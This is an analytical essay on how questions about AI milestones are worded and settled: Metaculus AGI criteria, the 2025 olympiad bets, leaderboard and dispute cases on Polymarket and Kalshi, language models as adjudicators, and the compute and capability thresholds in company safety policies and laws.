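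The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Of the eight clauses in the two questions, this is probably still the most informative about what AI cannot reliably do. The words "satisfactorily" and "equivalent" leave a lot to the adjudicator, but the loose wording is useful because kits go out of production. By March 2026 the question linked to an archived copy of the manufacturer's assembly guides.

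The remaining requirements are benchmark scores. MMLU, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, from law to physics. APPS is a set of programming problems, and the system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level ones with its first answer, so it can't generate many programs and submit the best one. Both benchmarks were ambitious targets in 2020 and 2021. Developers have since moved on to harder ones, so a model may be well able to reach the required score without anyone publishing the result.

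Metaculus also changed the MMLU clause while the question was open. The older text required a mean accuracy of 90% across all subjects and at least 75% in each. The version of 15 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has only the 90% mean. Dropping the 75% minimum was reasonable, because a benchmark this large contains some wrong answers in its key, and enough of them in one subject could keep even a perfect system below the minimum. But the change meant that people who had made forecasts under the old text were now predicting a slightly easier event.

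The Manifold market shows how such a change can spread confusion. It is supposed to resolve "according to the same criteria" as Metaculus, but it quotes the older text. A system that averages 92% but gets 70% in its worst subject would meet the requirement on Metaculus and fail the one printed on Manifold. Gil describes a cleaner way to correct a question after people have started forecasting. The platform opens a new question with better wording, closes the old one to new forecasts, and later scores the old one on its original terms.

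### What the two forecasts measure

In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. By October 2025 it had moved to 17 October 2027, and by June 2026 to 23 June 2028. Each time, the forecast date was almost exactly two years away, even though AI improved enormously over those 18 months.

One explanation is that forecasters saw little connection between AI progress and the remaining clauses. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, whatever progress AI makes, its median date stays the same distance ahead. A distance of two years corresponds to a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or about 29%, each year. That would be a reasonable way to forecast whether a hobbyist or company will test a model on *Montezuma's Revenge* and document the result. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, since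 forecasters also have to move their dates later when an expected event fails to occur. Between July and October 2026, with the question still open, the median was 3 September 2027, ten months earlier than in June.

The median forecast for the stronger question went from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025. It then moved earlier, to September 2032 in March 2026 and to 8 November 2030 in the later Metaculus figures. The middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036, and this question was also still open. Much of the uncertainty is probably about robots, which most definitions of AGI leave out. DeepMind's levels and the LEAP panel both consider only non-physical work. The 2030 median is therefore not a forecast for AGI in that sense, and the date for software alone could be considerably earlier.

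Requiring four results together makes a false alarm less likely, because a system without general ability would have to pass all four tests. But one neglected clause can keep the question from resolving. Suppose a capable system exists, and each of four clauses independently has a 90% chance of being met and documented within a year. The chance of meeting and documenting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If nobody is interested in one of the tests and its chance is only 30%, the combined chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.3, or about 22%. In Dafoe's terms, P(Y | E) is then far from 1, even though the system has the ability and three of the tests work well.

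Some people worry instead that resolution criteria are too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* asks whether the first system to meet Metaculus' criteria will deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator gives the example of a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself. The price implied a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak, but only seven people had traded, and the creator will resolve the market based on their own feeling about the system.

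These problems carry over to other forecasts. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast was 28. If an Atari game delays the start of that interval by two years, the interval will look two years shorter, and readers could mistake this for faster progress.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and OpenAI announced a result at the same level. Several platforms had asked whether an AI would win gold, so they all had to apply their criteria to the same event.

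| Forecast | What "yes" required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | An AI built before the contest reaches gold by 2025 | Christiano confirmed "yes" |
| Manifold | Either man acknowledges that it happened | Resolved "yes" in December 2025 |
| Polymarket | One of two named prize bodies shows that an AI won | Traders valued "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar |
| Metaculus | The winning AI is open source | Still open in October 2025 |

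The prediction came from a public argument between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They first considered the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition that required developers to release the AI's code before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky objected that such a "foolish little real-world obstacle" could make the answer "no" even if AI had the technical capability he was predicting.

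The problem raised in that objection later occurred on Polymarket. The market's opening sentence said it would resolve to "yes" if any AI got a gold medal by the end of 2025. A later sentence named the resolution sources as the Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, another competition for open models. Neither had awarded its prize to Google or OpenAI, whose systems were not open. Traders exchanged about $1 million on the question, and by the end a "yes" share was worth a tenth of a cent. Someone who bought "yes" after reading only the opening sentence would have lost nearly all their money, even though they were right about AI.

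Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) states its open-source condition in the title. The question stayed open after the contest, and in October 2025 its forecasters expected a result around August 2026. "Not yet" was a sensible answer. Openness matters to people who want to study a system or who worry about who can get hold of it, and because the condition is in the title, the question doesn't mislead people who want to know only about capability.

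Christiano required the AI to exist before the olympiad, because one built afterward may have trained on the problems and their solutions. This clause caused the longest discussion on Manifold. In the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader argued that OpenAI's o3 should count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems and OpenAI could confirm it had never seen them. Another disagreed, citing the clause, and bet 10,000 units of play money on "no". Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

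Both traders had a point. Verifying that the 2024 problems were absent from the training data would have protected the test just as well as requiring an early build date. But outsiders can check a date far more easily than training data, as the SAT clause shows. The build-date rule also left unclear whether a system finished before the contest but announced afterwards would count. Another participant thought it should if its training data came from before the contest.

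When OpenAI announced its result in July, the Manifold price rose to 93%. One commenter under Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. The market resolved on 9 December, after Christiano had confirmed the result. Letting the two forecasters decide the outcome worked well because Christiano was willing to concede, but it would have been risky with someone who had more to lose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, also counts the gold medal as a hit.

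Christiano also made a second prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but he committed in advance to a rule that normally selected problem 6. Commenters objected that problems that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and Christiano agreed that no mechanical definition of "hardest" was very good. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, the only problem that neither Google's nor OpenAI's system solved. Two reasonable indicators of mathematical ability therefore gave opposite results at the same contest.

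Christiano had also worked out in advance how much a gold medal would matter. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of credit relative to Christiano. If not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds, though he expected a smaller change if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Putting these figures on record made it hard for him to dismiss the result later.

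### Markets on the "best" AI model

Some questions are resolved using a source that changes every day. Polymarket regularly runs markets on which company has the best AI model and resolves them using the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October*, the October 2025 winner would be the company whose model had the highest score at noon New York time on 31 October. Google won, and trading in the market totaled $4.7 million.

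The rules also required "style control" to be off. Voters tend to prefer long answers with attractive formatting, and style control adjusts the scores for this, which brings them closer to measuring the content. The setting can change the order of the models, so the meaning of "best" in the title depends on a choice that many traders would never have thought about, although the rules state it plainly.

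If two companies tied in October 2025, the one that came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI. This rule is arbitrary, but the market needed some way to break ties, and fixing one in advance is better than arguing afterwards. Making ties unlikely is more important. Suppose the site rounds scores to whole points and the gap between the top two models is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. The rounded scores would then be equal about 2.5% of the time, which is enough to matter to someone with a large position.

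Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* has more careful rules. It resolves by the model's rank on the leaderboard and breaks ties by score, including decimals that the page doesn't display. Alphabetical order applies only if the exact scores are equal, so it is now very unlikely to decide the outcome.

The switch from score to rank is probably less significant than it looks. The arena has traditionally given models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically, so several companies can share first place. The highest-scoring model is always among them, because no other model can be clearly better than it. If the score then breaks the tie, the same company wins as under the old rule. The new wording would change the winner only if the arena changed how it calculates ranks, which Polymarket doesn't control.

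If the leaderboard is unavailable at noon on 31 December, the market does not resolve until it returns. If it disappears permanently, the rules call for "another resolution source" without naming one. A bigger limitation is that the leaderboard contains only models that visitors can try there, so a company with a much stronger internal model could still lose. These markets are well designed for predicting a public ranking on a particular day, but they are a weaker measure of which company leads in AI.

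### Two tests of AI as a forecaster

AI systems now enter forecasting contests, and two contests in 2026 gave different impressions of whether they had overtaken people. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which covers a wide variety of events, for the first time in September. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with about 661 points, ahead of the best human at 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

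In a separate comparison on Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result doesn't prove that the teams are equal, but it is a clear change from 2025.

| Period | Professionals' lead over the bot team, in points per question |
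|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The two results are compatible because one ranks individuals and the other compares teams. One excellent or lucky bot can win the Cup, while a team's forecast averages out individual luck and mistakes. The choice of bots matters even more. When Wilson combined all 274, they trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the ranking of individuals, the top four were all professionals. A question such as "Will AI forecast better than humans by the end of 2026?" could therefore resolve "yes" if judged by the winner of the Cup, stay undecided if judged by the best teams, and resolve "no" if judged by the average bot.

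Good AI forecasters might reduce the need for precise criteria, but checking their accuracy would still require questions that can be resolved. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets cover few subjects and that people game their resolution criteria. An AI will give a probability for any question, including one that no market could settle.

AI progress is also the subject these forecasters have predicted worst. Alexander writes that both people and machines with excellent records elsewhere have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One surprise at 5% would be weak evidence against the forecasters, but Alexander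 describes a long series of surprises. The wording of this question would also matter, because the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize. A question that relied on the award would resolve "no" for 2026 despite the proof in November.

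## Who settles a disputed resolution

Even a carefully worded question needs someone to decide whether the words fit what happened. Forecasting platforms differ in who decides. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on events, makes the decision itself, while Polymarket leaves disputed cases to the holders of a cryptocurrency.

| Platform | Who decides | Who could profit from a wrong ruling |
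|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Usually the question's author | The author, if they have bet on the question |
| Metaculus | Staff, or a named council for a few important questions | Forecasters competing for points and prizes |
| Kalshi | An internal team and a review committee | Traders, and Kalshi itself if the ruling pleases its best customers |
| Polymarket | Token holders, after two disputes | Token holders who have bet on the market |

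Manifold lets authors resolve their own questions. This works well when the author is honest, because authors know best what they meant by a question. Since the stakes are play money, a dishonest author can't do much damage. Metaculus lets authors resolve only their own private questions, which don't count towards public rankings.

For questions that could be among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people named in the criteria whose judgment settles the matter. Forecasters then know in advance whose judgment they are predicting, which nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have known about the two companies' AGI panel. Metaculus staff resolve questions that have no council. A wrong ruling matters even if staff have no bet on the question, because some tournaments pay cash prizes.

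At Kalshi, an operations team checks outcomes against sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Customers bet against one another, so Kalshi doesn't automatically gain from either answer. But it could still have a reason to favor one side if its largest traders are all on it, because it wants to keep them as customers.

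### How a Polymarket dispute works

Polymarket's international platform relies on UMA (Universal Market Access), a separate system with its own token. Polymarket sets out the steps in its documentation:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the answer within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
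3. A dispute starts a second round, in which someone proposes an answer again.
4. If someone disputes that answer too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate it on Discord, a chat service.
5. The token holders vote for about two days. They first submit their votes in a coded form that nobody else can read, then reveal them.

The process takes four to six days, and trading continues throughout. Voters must stake their tokens to take part, and they get one vote per token. Stakers who choose the losing answer or don't vote lose 0.1% of their stake, according to a guide to Polymarket. If voters use too few tokens or no answer gets enough support, the vote rolls over to another round, up to four times.

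A voter's penalty depends on how others vote. Let q be the probability that "yes" wins the vote, and let S be the value of the voter's stake. The expected penalty is 0.001 × S × (1 − q) for voting "yes" and 0.001 × S × q for voting "no". A voter who wants only to avoid the penalty should therefore vote "yes" whenever q is above 50%, even if they think the true answer is "no".

UMA's *The power of blind consensus* argues that secret voting makes collusion risky, so telling the truth is the safest choice. This is convincing when the truth is obvious, because each voter can expect the others to see it. But on an ambiguous question, voters may do better by following whoever seems most influential on Discord.

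DL News reported that in 26 of 30 disputes the winning answer received at least 95% of the vote. Easy cases would produce such majorities too, but the outlet also saw a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view.

### Voters who have placed bets

Polymarket calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter". Barron's tested this claim on a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). In 36 of them, at least one voter also had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

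This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, because someone who honestly thinks the answer is "yes" will often bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the votes in question were too small to change any outcome. Still, a judge who had bet on a case would normally have to step aside, even if they were honest.

A Wall Street Journal investigation found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*. The two investigations evidently counted differently, and neither could identify bets placed through accounts not linked to a voter. The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, which makes Lambur's reply less reassuring.

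The penalty is too small to deter a voter with a large bet. Someone with $1 million of staked tokens loses about $1,000 by ending up in the minority, and could easily have $50,000 at stake in the result. The stronger protection is supposed to be the cost of buying enough tokens to control a vote. But in May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth roughly $46 million, and a month later a single disputed market, on a peace deal with Iran, had reached $345 million in trading volume, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). These figures show that the protection has not grown with the markets, but not that an attack would be profitable, because the same contract may change hands many times and trading volume therefore overstates what anyone can win. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging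 that the process is open to manipulation.

### Did Cardi B perform?

In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced in the background and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. The law firm Steptoe reports that people had traded more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform, and over $10 million on Polymarket's.

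Polymarket ruled "yes", reasoning that her live, in-person presence counted as a performance under its rules. Kalshi's stricter rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to make the answer "no". But Kalshi considered it unclear whether she had sung, and invoked a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules don't address. It froze trading and settled at the last traded prices, paying 26 cents for each "yes" contract and 74 cents for each "no". A winning contract would normally have paid a dollar.

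One trader who had backed "yes" complained to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and asked for about $3,700. The regulator replied that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks. Traders who had backed "no" also had a grievance, because Kalshi's own definition entitled them to the other 26 cents if she did not sing.

Polymarket's difficulty was deciding what "perform" means. Kalshi had mostly settled that in advance, but it couldn't establish a fact its definition depended on. Steptoe recommends specifying beforehand which evidence will decide the outcome, such as broadcast footage. A rule requiring that a performer's voice or instrument be audible on the official broadcast would probably have produced a clear "no".

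Three months later, a Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the company avoids disputes through contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". Its contract on the halftime show covered a guest who only danced, but had no provision for cases where it was unclear whether a guest was singing.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has mostly worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. A 2025 Polymarket question on whether he would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June attracted over $200 million in trading (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

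He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some people called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or he had no tie. Traders proposed both "yes" and "no", and others disputed both proposals, so the question went to UMA's token holders, who chose "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" complained that the voters were subjective and too few. Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

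Everyone in this case could look at the same photographs, and they disagreed only about the word "suit," which had seemed too familiar to define. A sentence saying whether a suit needs matching pieces or a tie would have prevented most of the dispute.

A trader known as RememberAmalek complained in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* that a single large token holder could decide markets worth millions. He also admitted to betting on how UMA would rule instead of on the facts. That is a sensible strategy, but it makes the price less useful to everyone else. If traders think Zelenskyy has worn a suit but expect the voters to say he hasn't, a price of 10 cents for "yes" reflects their forecast of the vote.

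### How often disputes happen, and why

Disputed resolutions are rare on Polymarket. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the platform's resolutions from public blockchain records up to 30 November 2025 and found 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Only 253 of those disputes came after a reset had started a new round. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months.

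The number of votes is growing quickly, though. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Bloomberg's figures, cited in Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*, are lower but also rose steeply, from 79 contracts a month to 230 within six months. Those 230 contracts had attracted more than $1 billion in trading.

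If question writers could predict which questions would be disputed, they could rewrite them. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They gave four models the rule text and dates for 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones, along with 12 worked examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time.

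The best model would do far worse in real use than 57% suggests, because disputes are rare. It caught 34% of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. In the full data set, 558 of 140,582 markets (0.4%) had disputes. At that rate, only about one in 150 of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation, and that clear wording is not decisive. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it shows only that these four models couldn't find a useful signal in the text. An experienced question writer might find one. For example, someone could have spotted beforehand that the word "suit" was a weakness.

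Kalshi defined "perform" with some care, but the definition still failed to settle an unexpected case. Authors can't reliably predict which of their questions will fail, so a milestone definition needs both precise text and a procedure that specifies who rules, what evidence they may use, how long they have, whether anyone can appeal, and what happens if they can't reach an answer.

### Could an AI be the adjudicator?

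Wen and colleagues had better results when they asked models to settle disputes that had already begun. Five models with web search ruled on 259 disputed markets that had since been resolved. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted as its ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling in 232 cases, or 89.6%, and Qwen Max in 231. The weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, agreed in 185.

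A model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. A model that answered "no" about Zelenskyy's suit would score a point, although many people think that ruling was wrong. The models may also have seen some of the answers. They were instructed to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing else kept them from reading later reports of the ruling. The paper compares the models with chance but not with a simple rule such as always answering "no", which could do well if most disputed markets end that way.

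Kota ran a tighter test on 1,189 Kalshi questions, using a search tool that filtered out pages published more than a day after the resolution date. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling 82.4% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote among three models reached 83.4%. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had given with high confidence.

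The most useful result is that the models were right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, though that still means about a dozen mistakes. Kota suggests settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. These models are well behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The division of labour still makes sense, provided traders can appeal an automatic ruling. An AI adjudicator has no bet of its own, but the company that built it might have an interest in the answer, particularly if the question is about AI.

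### Clarifications after trading begins

When a question turns out to be unclear, the platform can add a clarification while people are still betting. Polymarket says its clarifications cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and that UMA's voters should take them into account. Since May 2025, UMA has displayed these clarifications in its voting app.

Nechepurenko identified 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions, and linked them to the requests for an answer that Polymarket sends UMA. One clarification can have several links, because a question gets a new request each time it is reset. In 1,426 of the 1,711 links (83%), the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer.

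Polymarket now normally creates the request when it sets up the market, so the interval covers most of the market's life. The figure therefore shows that traders often had money at stake when the clarification arrived, not that Polymarket usually rewrites the rules during a dispute. Nechepurenko could not date the underlying events, so it is unknown how many clarifications came after the outcome was apparent. The data also don't show that clarifications changed any rulings.

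In March 2026, two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it, and he said, "I have." About $12 million on Polymarket depended on whether the two would talk that month. Chinese state media, which usually reports their calls, never confirmed one. On 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of UMA's votes announced a "yes" on Discord, and the market's probability of "yes" rose to 96.5%. Polymarket then said there was no "consensus of credible reporting" of a conversation in March. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "no".

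In its statement, Polymarket applied the rules to the evidence, which was supposed to be the voters' job, and did not explain what any word in the question meant. "No" may well have been the better answer, but the company in effect made the ruling while the token holders remained formally responsible for it.

A later dispute, over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in time, raised a similar complaint. On 1 June 2026 Polymarket added that confirmation "outside of the market's time frame does not qualify", and UMA's voters upheld "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. One trader argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and that the voters had to follow them. People need to know before they bet whether the deadline applies only to the event or also to its confirmation.

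Metaculus is more cautious about clarifying questions. Its staff prefer to do so soon after a question opens, when forecasters can still adjust without losing much, or when the added detail would not substantially change the meaning. If a clarification would be unfair to people who read the text differently, staff may void the question instead.

### When wording and intent conflict

David Manheim, a forecaster who has written about question design, proposes that adjudicators follow a question's wording when it is clear, even if the result isn't what the author had in mind. He would have them use the author's intent to choose between possible readings when the wording is unclear.

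Suppose someone writes a question about whether Congress will pass a particular gun bill, identified by its number, and Congress passes the same provisions in another bill. The writer probably cared about the provisions, but the wording is clear, so the answer is "no". Manheim would prefer the wording "a bill such as" this one, which is vaguer but less likely to give the wrong answer in a case that matters.

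The rule protects people who relied on the text, and it gives the adjudicator a better basis than personal preference when the text doesn't settle the question. But people can disagree about whether the text is clear. Another forecaster, replying to Manheim, cited a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to him and to its author, but not to someone else predicting on it. An adjudicator who can choose whether to call the wording clear can also choose whether intent matters, and so may be able to reach whichever answer they like.

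In the suit market, a voter who thought "suit" clearly meant matching pieces would answer "no" without considering intent. Another voter who found the word unclear would ask what the author wanted to know, and might answer "yes" if that was whether Zelenskyy would give up his wartime clothes for formal ones.

Metaculus considers a question unfair to at least one forecaster if two of them have read the criteria diligently and reached different but reasonable interpretations. This is a better test than asking the adjudicator whether the text seems clear. But people with money at stake can always produce a disagreement, so only readers with nothing to gain should count. Intent is also easier to use if the question's author wrote it down at the start, because an author who explains it only after the event may remember whichever intention suits them.

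### Annulment and partial payment

Metaculus has two ways to close a question that has no fair answer. It resolves the question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. Under these rules, Kalshi's Cardi B question would be ambiguous, and the suit market might be annulled.

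Real-money prediction markets have more options. UMA's voters can choose a 50–50 split, and Kalshi used the last traded price. The table shows what each would mean for two people who bet against each other, one paying 40 cents for "yes" and the other 60 cents for "no".

| Ruling | "Yes" buyer | "No" buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gains 60 cents | Loses 60 cents |
| No | Loses 40 cents | Gains 40 cents |
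| 50–50 split | Gains 10 cents | Loses 10 cents |
| Kalshi's 26 and 74 cents | Loses 14 cents | Gains 14 cents |
| Annulled, with stakes returned | No change | No change |

Annulment seems fairest for these two, but most markets are more complicated. Someone may have bought "yes" at 40 cents and sold it at 70 before the event, and returning every stake would mean taking back that profit. Annulment also gives anyone who expects to lose a reason to argue that the question was ambiguous.

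A 50–50 split is simple, but it rewards whoever holds the less likely answer. If "yes" is trading at 5 cents, a split multiplies its value by ten, so "yes" holders have a strong incentive to make the outcome look uncertain.

Settling at the last price avoids that windfall and lets earlier trades stand, but one late trade can set the price. A trader with 100,000 "yes" contracts would gain $10,000 by pushing the price up 10 cents just before a freeze. An average over several hours would be harder to manipulate, and Polymarket already uses time-weighted averages to settle bets on cryptocurrency prices. Even an average is partly circular, because traders are also predicting how the exchange will rule.

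A platform can also let a ruling stand and compensate the losers itself. Polymarket once refunded traders after declaring that UMA "got this resolution wrong". The disputed market was probably a 2024 one on whether Barron Trump was involved in launching a cryptocurrency. Lambur defended the voters' "no" in that market to DL News as the "least bad answer". Refunds give the platform a reason to write better questions, but traders can't count on them unless the rules say when they apply.

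For a forecast, annulment is usually the best of these remedies, because a missing score does less harm than a misleading one. It works less well when a milestone triggers a payment or a duty. If an adjudicator annuls the question of whether a company has built AGI, the company still needs to know whether it owes its partner money. A contract therefore has to specify a default outcome, and the party that benefits from it will have a reason to keep the question unresolved.

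## Capability thresholds in company safety policies and in law

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or a law requires stronger precautions. Forecasting platforms can annul a question that has no fair answer, but a developer with a finished model must decide whether to take the precautions. The leading AI companies have written thresholds that describe what a model can do. Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining ability and instead use input thresholds, which are based on the computing power used to train a model.

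### Thresholds based on computing power

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers). SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers can work out in advance where a model will fall. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

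6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Officials can check the figure against records of chips and running time, and nobody has to decide what counts as skill.

A fixed threshold can miss more capable models over time because the same number of operations produces more ability every year. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, better algorithms make training three times as efficient in a year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a model with that ability would be below both thresholds. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a finished model with better software, as happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

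The EU law allows for some of this. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The developer may argue that the model doesn't pose the risks the law targets. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Computing power is therefore a first filter, and officials can correct the results.

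SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes capability thresholds. The legislature left the companies to define those thresholds themselves, which is harder than defining which developers the law covers.

Companies have also used inputs as a first filter. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required full testing of a model if its "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, was at least four times that of the last model tested, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Input thresholds work well for this purpose because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary round of tests.

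### Thresholds based on ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for hacking. In 2025, Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to investigate, but its July 2026 table of thresholds doesn't include it.

These thresholds describe the danger directly, which makes them hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A test can measure how much better students plan an experiment with a model's help, but someone has to decide whether the improvement is significant and whether it would carry over to a real attempt to build a weapon.

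The companies also set different bars for what sounds like the same ability.

| Policy | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, or is expected to, plausibly because of automation; or AI could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
| OpenAI "high", April 2025 | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
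| OpenAI "critical", April 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates; or AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |

A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "critical" level. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to decide whether a doubling is substantial. A headline that a company has "crossed its threshold for AI research" therefore means little without the policy's name and date.

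### How Anthropic reworded its research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times, and its published versions show how the definition changed.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can do an entry-level remote researcher's job, or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate thresholds with different safeguards |
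| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic will "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would expect without AI's help; or AI could replace all its research staff |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The expected or observed rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

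"Effective scaling" in the first version means growth in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This growth compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

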